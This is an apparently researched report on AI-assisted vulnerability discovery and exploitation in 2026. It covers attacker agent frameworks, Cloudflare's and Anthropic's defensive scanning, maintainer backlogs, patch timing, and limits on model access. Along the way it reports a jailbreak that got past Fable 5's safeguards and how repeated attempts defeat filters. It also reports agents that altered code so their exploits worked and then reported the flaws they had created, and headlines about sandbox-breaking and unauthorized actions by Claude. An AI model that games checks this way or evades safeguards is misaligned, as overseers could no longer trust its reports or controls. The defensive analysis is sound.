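Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an existing AI hacking tool, so it did not have to design its own. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that its developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, nine days before CrowdStrike saw the group start using it. Other people's versions and a paid edition were still in use at the end of November. One copy had a backdoor, so downloading a free harness can be risky.

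Other cases from around the same time follow a similar pattern:

- Zorz also reports on a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers got in by hand, waited two weeks and only then installed an agent from an open-source framework. The agent helped them take over administrators' accounts within three to four days.
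- The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who attack on behalf of a ransomware business. They aimed at an estimated 62 organisations, and people approved the agents' actions.
- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker whose agent accidentally put its own files on the open internet. The agent was a general-purpose one running on DeepSeek, and it downloaded exploits that other people had already published.

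In each case the attacker connected a model to an existing harness. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant at the end of October, treats these frameworks as a distinct class of threat and advises organisations on how to protect themselves.

### An unattended system in November

The November report includes the system, mentioned earlier, that turned published patches into exploits. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that Google found the system, which it calls exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system was connected to several models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines. It watched for new patches to popular web software, then drafted and ran exploits for the flaws they fixed, without anyone approving the steps. The operator seemed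 most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as a first, and it was one compared with September. But the system worked on flaws that were already public, so the published accounts are still consistent with the narrower statement from September that nobody had seen an automated system find and exploit zero-days against real targets.

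It is hard to tell how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data from victims, so its operator had broken into at least one system. But it also held ordinary attack scripts, including ones for guessing passwords, and some of the data may have come from those. The accounts do not give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

They also don't say who or what designed the system. A Russian comment in its settings file tells the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant talking to its user, so a model may have helped write the framework, as in the September case. Even if it did, writing a program on request is not the same as searching over designs.

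Riley also reports two cases in which attackers used open-source agent frameworks for particular steps of an attack. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace industry. The other modified PentAGI and used it to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Modifying a public framework takes some engineering, but much less than building one.

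Google suggests that attackers have reason to prefer known flaws, because a patch gives a model limited material to study, whereas a search for a zero-day has to cover a whole program and may find nothing. In the cost identity, r is lower and y is higher for known flaws. Attackers also have to act before victims install the patch, and models have made that easier by shortening the time it takes to write an exploit.

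An agent that acts without supervision leaves a lot of evidence, a drawback that the identity leaves out. Otto says the tools give up stealth for speed. This supports Maschmeyer's view that AI is bad at deception, a weakness that matters most when the target is well guarded.

### Who designed the harnesses

| Case | Harness | Flaw | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, criminal zero-day | None described | New | Style and content of the exploit script |
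| September, credential theft | Put together with a chatbot's help | No new flaw reported | Investigation of the intrusion |
| October, ARTEX | Ready-made | No new flaw reported | Transcripts of the agents' work |
| November, exploit_agent | Designer unknown | Known | Files on an exposed server |
| November, CAIRN and PentAGI | Ready-made, one of them modified | None specified | Not explained in detail |

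None of these cases shows an attacker using a synthesised harness, the kind of automatically designed team that AgentFlow used to find zero-days in Chrome. Only one case involves a confirmed new flaw, and it is not among those with a known harness.

This is weaker evidence of absence than it may seem, because a finished harness consists of code and text whether a person or a program designed it. An investigator who found AgentFlow's final team on a criminal's server would see agents, their instructions and the links between them. Unless the server also held records of the search, the investigator might well assume that a person had written it all.

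The cases are also a biased sample. Google, Unit 42 and the researchers behind the ransomware case all learned what they did because somebody, or somebody's agent, left a server open. Such a sample misses careful attackers, who are more likely to search privately for zero-days. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in May that for every zero-day traced to AI "there are probably many more out there" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is an informed guess that can't be checked against the public record, because the record leaves those cases out.

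### A reporter's six hours

In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter who covers security but does not write code, describes how he looked for a flaw himself. His attempt is an unusually direct test of the claim that AI has lowered the skill needed to find one. He had the idea in October, during a run of AI-related incidents that became known as "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, presents those incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge.

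Otto spent six hours and used two free language models to find a flaw in an add-on for WordPress, a program for running websites. More than 40,000 sites use the add-on. He reported the flaw to a company that handles such reports, which confirmed it 24 hours later, and the flaw received a CVE number.

Otto used the model without a team of agents. He followed its instructions on what to install and what to look for, often without knowing what the terms meant, and returned with the results. In effect, he did the job of the harness. A plain agent could do most of those steps without him, so the case is better evidence about the model than about harness design.

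Otto concludes that for many kinds of bug, the barrier to discovery has disappeared. His experience shows that a beginner with free tools can find a real flaw in widely used software, but not how often this happens. If only one beginner in five could do the same in six hours, a single success would not be surprising, and a reporter who found nothing might not have published a story. He also didn't compare his result with that of a beginner who had six hours and a search engine but no model.

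The target was also much easier than a browser, and Otto doubts that the bug is a major one. He found and reported it, which is different from using it in an attack. He did not have to pay for the expert check that confirmed it. Otto got the idea from remarks by OpenAI's Michael Aiello about open-source maintainers who receive too many poor AI-written reports. If thousands of beginners do what Otto did, finding bugs will cost them almost nothing, and people like those maintainers will have to check the reports.

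### What has become cheaper

Attackers now seem to need less human time for each target, at least when they use known methods. The best evidence comes from Vapor Panda, because CrowdStrike was already following the group before it used AI. Zorz reports that the group's list of targets grew when it began using ARTEX. This compares only one group before and after, and it may have had other reasons to expand, such as new orders from whoever employs it. Still, a few operators probably could not have worked through 200 organisations in 11 days by hand.

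No public case gives the cost of a successful attack. The accounts include targets, hours and tokens, but not the attackers' wages, their failures or what they gained. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Faster work usually takes less labour and so costs less, but an attacker can also go faster by spending more.

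The evidence is much more limited for new flaws. Among Google's examples here, the May case is the only zero-day that Google attributes to AI, and the attackers might have found that flaw without a model. Attackers may already be secretly finding zero-days more cheaply, but the public cases don't show whether they are.

In the invented example, a small user gained most from automatic design because the alternative was paying an engineer $50,000. If an attacker can instead download a suitable harness for free, F is zero and a confirmed flaw costs $1,600 at any scale. Paying $5,000 for an automatic search then makes sense only if the resulting harness works better than the free one.

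How much better the new harness must be depends on how many programs the attacker examines with it. If the share of reports that are real stays the same, an attacker who examines ten programs would break even only if the new harness found 1.75 flaws per program instead of 0.5, while one who examines a thousand would break even at about 0.51. So when a good free harness exists, large users have the most reason to pay for automatic design, and small users can manage without it.

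That reasoning does not hold where the free harness finds nothing. A general framework may do well on neglected websites and still have almost no chance of finding a flaw in a browser that experts and fuzzers have searched for years. To find one there, an attacker would need a better harness, a better model or both, and designing the harness automatically could save a lot of skilled work. But most of the attackers in these cases had easier ways to break in.

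## Whether defenders can find and fix flaws first

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as one exploit works. A defender who finds the same flaw has to check that it is real, prove it, make sure nobody has already reported it and tell the software's maker, who then has to write and release a fix. Users are no safer until they install it. Agents have made the early steps much faster, but the later ones still mostly depend on people.

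### How Cloudflare turns candidates into fixes

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the company's own system in unusual detail. Cloudflare's engineers began with written audit instructions for a single repository, the store of code for one project. About six weeks later they had a harness that could search 128 repositories. They designed it by hand but used Mythos Preview to improve early versions, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One stage of the finished system rewrites the instructions for queued tasks when earlier tasks have failed, which is a small step towards automatic design.

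The search starts with agents that read the code and write down who might attack it and how. Other agents then each look for one type of flaw in one part of the program, and can compile and run pieces of it to test their ideas. To file a finding, an agent must name the attacker and the barrier that the flaw would let them cross. This removes empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it.

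In Cloudflare's system, ordinary code checks that the files named in each report exist. Another agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the report. Each finding also needs a proof-of-concept test that runs on the original code. Cloudflare requires the original code because agents sometimes edited a program until their exploit worked and then reported the flaw they had created.

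The surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model and also receives reports from another harness. It removes duplicates, judges whether an outsider could reach each flaw in the live service, and drafts fixes. The totals by June 2026 were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | about 12,057 |
| In the second system, with the other harness's findings | 13,841 |
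| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as misfiled or low risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to act on | 7,245 |

Almost two in five findings in the second system were duplicates. Removing them is hard because two reports can describe the same mistake in different words and point to different files. Checking every pair among 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons. Cloudflare therefore uses ordinary code to list the few findings that share files, functions or unusual terms, and an agent then decides whether one fix would resolve several of them.

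Cloudflare gives typical times for a repository of 30,000 lines of code. The search takes three to four hours and yields about 100 findings, and triage takes up to three more hours and leaves 80. Drafting each fix takes about five minutes, so engineers have 80 proposed fixes to review within about 14 hours. The ten or so most serious fixes reach the live service in five days, and the rest follow over 15 to 20 days. Most of the time after the agents finish goes to human review and a cautious release.

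Skipping human review would be risky. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. The newer system runs a test that must fail before the patch and pass after it, but it usually runs only the test for that flaw, so a person still approves every change.

The published totals include the 7,245 findings for engineers but not how many of those the engineers fixed. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it has offered customers a service based on this harness since September. It is unusually well placed to fix flaws, because it owns the code and runs it on its own servers. It can install a fix for all its customers without having to persuade an outside maintainer.

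### Found, confirmed and fixed

Researchers who find flaws in other people's software usually depend on someone else to fix them, so the number found is a poor guide to the number fixed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided part of this problem by planting flaws in copies of real programs and asking the competing systems to patch them as well as find them. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%.

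The systems did less well on the 18 real flaws they came across. They produced 11 patches, all for Java programs and none for the six flaws in C, according to the figures in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch from a competing system is also only a proposal until a maintainer accepts it.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task can also mislead, because it is the cost of each success that earned points, such as a proof or a patch, and several teams could score on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found. A single team would have spent much less, since all seven were searching the same code. Less than a quarter of the total went on language models.

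One of those teams has since built a stronger system, described in *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agents mark suspicious places in a program, check them and then direct a fuzzer at the most likely ones. It found 36 of the competition's 40 planted flaws in C and C++, seven more than the winner. The total cost was $1,786, or about $50 per flaw found. The test was easier than the contest, because the researchers gave the system the right fuzz harness for each flaw, whereas the competitors had to try many.

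FuzzingBrain V2 also found 41 new flaws in 19 open-source projects, and the researchers reported all of them. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 when the paper appeared, though its abstract gives a different count of 29 flaws, all fixed. Maintainers confirmed every flaw in 12 of the projects and none in the other seven. Those who responded usually fixed the problem, so the main obstacle seems to have been getting a response. The total later reached 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev.

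### Project Glasswing's growing backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is far larger. It started in April 2026 and gives selected partners a Mythos model to search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone.

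Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. The table compares the 2 November totals with figures for May, which come from an Anthropic progress report and a message on an Openwall (2026) mailing list.

| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
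| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Patches always lag behind reports, and many of the reports were probably less than two months old in November, so the share patched will eventually be higher than 12%. Even so, at three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the November backlog alone.

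Flaws also wait to be reported. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 valid, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after this review. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It calls human review "the rate limiting step". It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check.

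The success rate of 94.2% from these reviews covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms examined, and they looked at the apparently serious ones first. Findings also count as valid if somebody had already reported them or if the maintainer does not intend to fix them. Mythos Preview is less reliable at rating a flaw's severity than at finding real flaws. By May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They judged 91% of them real but agreed with the rating for only 62%.

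The security company VulnCheck draws a much harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts just 217 fixes, with only 15 added between early September and early November. KIberblick traced the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws are gone. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the argument, but its main complaint still holds, since 629 is also a small share of 5,087.

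VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the flaws matter little, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed serious flaws before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of the project.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Part of Anthropic's answer is the ledger, where it publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a finding without being noticed, but a match doesn't show that the finding was correct.

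Anthropic has moved much faster on its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An "issue" may be as minor as a bad setting, so the number is not comparable with 629 flaws in published software. Still, the faster pace fits Cloudflare's experience that owning the code removes much of the delay.

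KIberblick runs its own small search and has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. It attributes this rate to checking every finding and supplying a proof before a maintainer sees it. That is plausible, but KIberblick may also have picked responsive projects. The number of reports per project doesn't explain why its fix rate differs from Anthropic's, because KIberblick sent an average of eight and Anthropic sent seven or eight.

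### The people who receive the reports

Those averages leave out reports from everyone else, and popular projects hear from many people at once. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg described curl's security team of seven, which received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a real security problem. For the few that did, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter, wrote a patch and prepared a public notice.

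If three people each spend two hours on every report, four reports a week take 24 hours of work, which is already a heavy load for a team with other things to do.

The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, reports made with AI were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Correct reports take more work than obviously false ones, which a team can close in minutes, because they have to go through every later step. Stenberg rejects the suggestion that curl should ignore reports from AI tools, because the flaws are real and curl's users would stay exposed to them.

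Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports and describes the main maintainers as overloaded. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so anyone who wants to help can now share most of the work.

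The drawback of this policy is that attackers can read about minor flaws before a fix exists. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit, so the policy is riskier than it would have been two years ago. But the alternative may be worse if exhausted maintainers leave serious reports unread.

In early November, curl received its first results from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the scanner as a response to the company's shortage of reviewers. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that a single email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The project used to get 45 security reports in three months. Assessing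 the claimed vulnerabilities at six hours each would take 270 hours.

These reports came with inputs that reproduce the problem and often with a suggested patch, so six hours may be too pessimistic. But many still failed the maintainers' check. VulnCheck lists the results for 34 of the scanner's reports to curl, which had decided on all but nine. It confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and judged that the other 19, about three-quarters of those decided, were not vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may be accurate reports of bugs that no attacker could exploit. VulnCheck notes a similar result from May, when five findings from Mythos Preview turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

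Professional auditors also have to sort through what agents report. ndurner describes an audit of software for the cryptocurrency Zcash by the consultancy Least Authority, which used agents and found six high-severity flaws. The auditors also reported many duplicates and false positives. A client paid for the time spent sorting them, whereas curl offers no rewards for reports and its maintainers must find the time themselves.

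Stenberg did not regret signing up for the scanner. He reasons that if Anthropic had not sent the 45 findings, other people with capable models and harnesses would have found and reported them separately. One batch in a consistent format is probably easier to handle than 45 reports from strangers. Still, most of the savings go to whoever runs the search. An agent's operator can send another report for a few dollars, and each report takes time the maintainers could have spent on fixes.

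### Flaws that do not crash the program

Most of the systems above are best at finding flaws that crash a program or corrupt its memory, because software can confirm those automatically, whatever the program is for. Logic flaws are harder for them to find. In December 2026 Anthropic published a test of four methods for finding logic flaws, which Pogorelec (2026) summarises in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

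The test used 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. The model received the unfixed code and had to submit an input that made the unfixed and fixed versions behave differently. In one set of trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, for example that unpacking a compressed file must give back the original.

| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Rule not given | Rule given |
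|---|---|---|
| Review of the code by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

A fourth method, symbolic execution, works through a program's possible paths with mathematical symbols in place of real inputs. It found no bugs without the rule. With the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

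Knowing the rule favours defenders, because the people who wrote a program know best what it should do, and much of that knowledge is not written down where an attacker could read it. If they record it, their agents may find nearly twice as many of these bugs as an outsider's. I infer this from 21 bugs in well-documented libraries, whose rules an attacker could often guess. The advantage may be larger for a company's private billing system, where only the staff know who is allowed to see which invoice.

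The gap also narrows as models improve. Without the rule, agents found one of the 21 bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 with Claude Mythos 5.2. All 21 bugs were already known, and some are not security flaws. In separate work, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security component Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel.

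### The race after a fix

Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In open-source projects, the change may be visible even earlier, when a maintainer adds it to the public code before users can install a release. Language models are good at reading such comparisons, and the exploit_agent system described above did this automatically.

A September 2026 study by Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the best overall view of whether defenders are finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly average.

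However, disclosures grew at least as fast. In 2025 attackers exploited roughly one in 380 new CVE entries. By late September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries that year, or about one exploited flaw for every 475 entries. The two periods do not match exactly, and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws, so the apparent decline may not be real. The figures do suggest that exploitation has not grown faster than disclosure. But they are counts of flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw can affect one company or ten thousand.

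Google attributes the rise mainly to fast, targeted use of serious known flaws and does not see a wave of new zero-days. The flaws that AI finds may also be more useful to attackers than the average flaw. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that they more often allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own programs on the victim's machine.

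Google's example is a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. An autonomous agent built by the security firm Hacktron AI found the flaw, which became public in February 2026. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within seven days five more. They stole data and installed further malicious software. A defender's agent had found the flaw first, but customers who had not yet updated were still exposed to these attacks. If Hacktron had not found it, an attacker might have done so later and used it before a fix existed. The discovery therefore didn't necessarily do more harm than good, but it left customers only days to respond.

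How much a faster exploit matters depends on how quickly users update. Suppose that half of the users who still lack a fix install it every h days. After t days, the share still exposed is

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

The table gives this share at the moment when attackers have a working exploit.

| Exploit ready after | Half update every 2 days | Half update every 10 days | Half update every 60 days |
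|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | almost none | 13% | 71% |
| 4 days | 25% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 day | 71% | 93% | 99% |

When the time to an exploit falls from 30 days to four, the slowest group, already badly exposed, becomes slightly more so. The largest change is in the middle column, among users who update within a few weeks, which used to be fast enough but no longer is. The formula underestimates the slowest group's exposure because it assumes that everyone updates eventually, and some devices never receive a fix.

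Organisations that update on a fixed schedule are even less likely to patch in time. A power company that installs patches every 90 days would have a new fix in place by the fourth day only about 4% of the time. It may have good reason to wait, since a faulty update could cut off the electricity supply.

Some companies are trying to patch faster. Cloudflare has spoken to several security teams that aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication. It doubts that this will work. If testing a change takes a day, a team can only meet the target by skipping the test, and the resulting bugs may be worse than the flaw. Cloudflare recommends designs that limit the harm a flaw can do, for instance by blocking dangerous requests before they reach the program or by separating parts of a system so that an intruder in one cannot enter the next. Cloudflare sells products that do this, but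 the advice is sound for anyone who can't update quickly, such as a power company.

Keeping flaws secret for longer would not solve the problem either. The number of duplicates among Anthropic's findings rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November, by VulnCheck's count. Some of these may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to other people finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If well-meaning researchers can find these flaws, attackers can too. Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for high and critical flaws. This would limit how long attackers have to find a flaw that its maintainers already know about, but it would give overloaded maintainers only a month to write and release a fix.

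### Searching before release

Defenders can avoid this race altogether by finding a flaw before the software ships, and attackers can do less about this than about any other advantage defenders have. No user has the faulty version, so no one needs to install a fix, and an attacker who studies the correction learns nothing useful. The maker also avoids coordinated disclosure, because no one outside needs to be told.

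FuzzingBrain V2 offers some evidence that checking recent changes to a program for new flaws is practical. In 20 of its 40 test cases, the system examined only a recent change to check whether it had introduced a flaw. It found the flaw in 18 of them, usually within minutes and at an average cost of around $20. The two failures cost more than $110 each because the system kept searching until its time ran out.

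That difference matters because all 20 changes contained a flaw, and most changes to real programs do not. A search that finds nothing tends to run to its limit. If a busy project accepts 500 changes a month and a fruitless search costs $100, checking them all would cost about $50,000 a month, which a large company could afford but a volunteer project could not. Cloudflare runs full scans only occasionally, the longest of which took over 14 hours, and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for individual changes. Visa has released its own harness as open source, so other companies can build on it.

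No current search is thorough enough to make a release safe by itself. Cloudflare found that one run of its early system caught only about half of the bugs that several runs did. In the EvoHunt tests, OpenAI's scanner Codex Security identified fewer than one in ten of the designated flaws. A better model may also appear just after a product ships. Least Authority delivered its Zcash audit, made with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, one day before Anthropic released Opus 4.8. Another researcher soon used the new model to find a critical flaw in Zcash that would have let someone counterfeit coins, though the audit covered only some parts of the system and may not have included the flawed one. Makers have to search their released software again with each stronger model and fix what they find before attackers exploit it.

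Searching before release also doesn't protect software that is already in use. The Linux flaw mentioned at the start of this report had been there for four years, and many older flaws remain in programs that nobody maintains. In a well-funded product with automatic updates, such as a browser, the number of old flaws can fall while fewer new ones are added. But a hospital that keeps an old version of a program because its scanners require it doesn't benefit from a careful search of the new version.

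## Whether limits on access can hold

A hospital that installs a fix months late would be safer if attackers couldn't use the best tools in the meantime. Companies and governments could try to keep those tools from attackers by restricting the model, the harness, the computing power or what people do with them. Defenders use the same tools, so every restriction hinders them too.

### Safeguards for everyone, or vetting for a few

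A developer that runs a model on its own servers can open it to everyone and block dangerous requests, or give a less restricted version to people it has checked. Anthropic does both with the same underlying model, which it released on 9 November as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

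Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they block exploit generation and penetration testing (trying to break into a system, normally with its owner's permission). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the user instead. A defender blocked by mistake therefore still gets some help, though it is weaker.

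Filters that block attackers can hardly avoid blocking legitimate users too, because attackers make up a small share of users. Suppose that 100,000 security requests include 100 from attackers, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Anthropic reports that in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If they are, and if users made similar requests of both models, most of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

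Filters also miss some forbidden requests. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model in this series, in June 2026. Somebody found a jailbreak (a way to make a model do what its safeguards forbid), and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Both were available again by 1 July. A new classifier blocked that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

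That figure covers only one technique. Even for that technique, if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer would probably notice so many blocked requests from one account, so a filter works much better when the developer also monitors accounts. The episode also shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within weeks, although honest users lose access too.

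Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, but this is consistent with the pause because classifiers that are good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. However, Anthropic judges its own classifiers and can end the pause whenever it is satisfied with them.

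OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both companies have released some models to selected partners first, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.

Vetting prevents more when the restricted model is further ahead of other models. In a test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%. Both models may have seen some of these flaws in training. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Mythos therefore has a modest lead in discovery. The earlier Mythos Preview had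 a much larger lead in exploitation on ExploitBench, so vetting probably limits exploit writing more than discovery.

### Who qualifies and who does not

By November, defenders could get access to Anthropic's strongest model in several ways. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes most of them.

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
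|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | All users | The model, with high-risk security work blocked |
| Claude Security | Companies on an Enterprise plan | Findings and suggested patches from a Mythos scan |
| Partners' security products | The partners' customers | Patches, alerts or other set outputs |
| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted organisations working on systems they may protect | Fewer blocks on other Claude models, and access to Mythos on application |
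| Project Glasswing | Protectors of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements | Mythos |

Claude Security and the partners' products don't let users talk to Mythos, so a customer can receive a patch but can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic argues that this greatly lowers the risk, because misuse is most likely when people can steer the model directly. The argument is stronger for exploits than for discovery, since a customer who receives a finding and a suggested patch still learns where the flaw is. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for customers to scan code they own, so its safety also depends on whether they respect that limit.

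The criteria favour established organisations. A hospital with an Enterprise plan can scan its own software, but a volunteer who maintains a popular program may have neither a plan nor a security team to apply for access. Anthropic offers some help through a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that secure open-source software. The credits pay for searches, but many maintainers need time to deal with vulnerabilities more than they need help finding them.

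Restrictions based on ownership can also exclude defenders. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic turned away companies controlled from China. The rule makes it harder for Chinese espionage groups to get access through a friendly company, but it would also exclude a Chinese-owned clinic that only wants to fix its booking system.

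Even a government body can lose access. Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute evaluates models, so its exclusion mainly makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards work. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. This restores some outside scrutiny, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

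### What a head start is worth

Supporters of vetting don't expect it to last for ever. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a window in which defenders can fix flaws before similar models reach attackers. If the window lasts L months and defenders fix R flaws a month, its direct benefit is

fixes gained = L × R

Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Of the flaws that Anthropic reported, open-source maintainers fixed about 97 a month from May to early November. At that rate, they would fix roughly 390 in four months, or 8% of the 5,087 reported by November. This excludes fixes that companies made in their own products, which may be far more numerous. For open-source software, doubling the speed of repair would produce as many extra fixes as doubling the length of the delay.

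### Open-weight models and resold accounts

Open-weight models could end such a head start. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is true of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't monitor its use, close an account or add a better filter.

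Open-weight models can already do serious work. AgentFlow found its ten Chrome flaws with one, Kimi K2.5, and EvoHunt's playbooks also improved small models from the Qwen family. On harder tasks, open-weight models were clearly behind in spring 2026. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long security tasks in software such as browser engines, left them out of one comparison because they had solved too few cases. Vetting can therefore still delay attackers on the hardest tasks, but probably only until open-weight models catch up.

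The developers of open-weight models could delay publishing the weights until defenders have had time to prepare, or a government could require them to. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so an American or European rule would cover only some of them. Governments also cannot recall copies that people already have.

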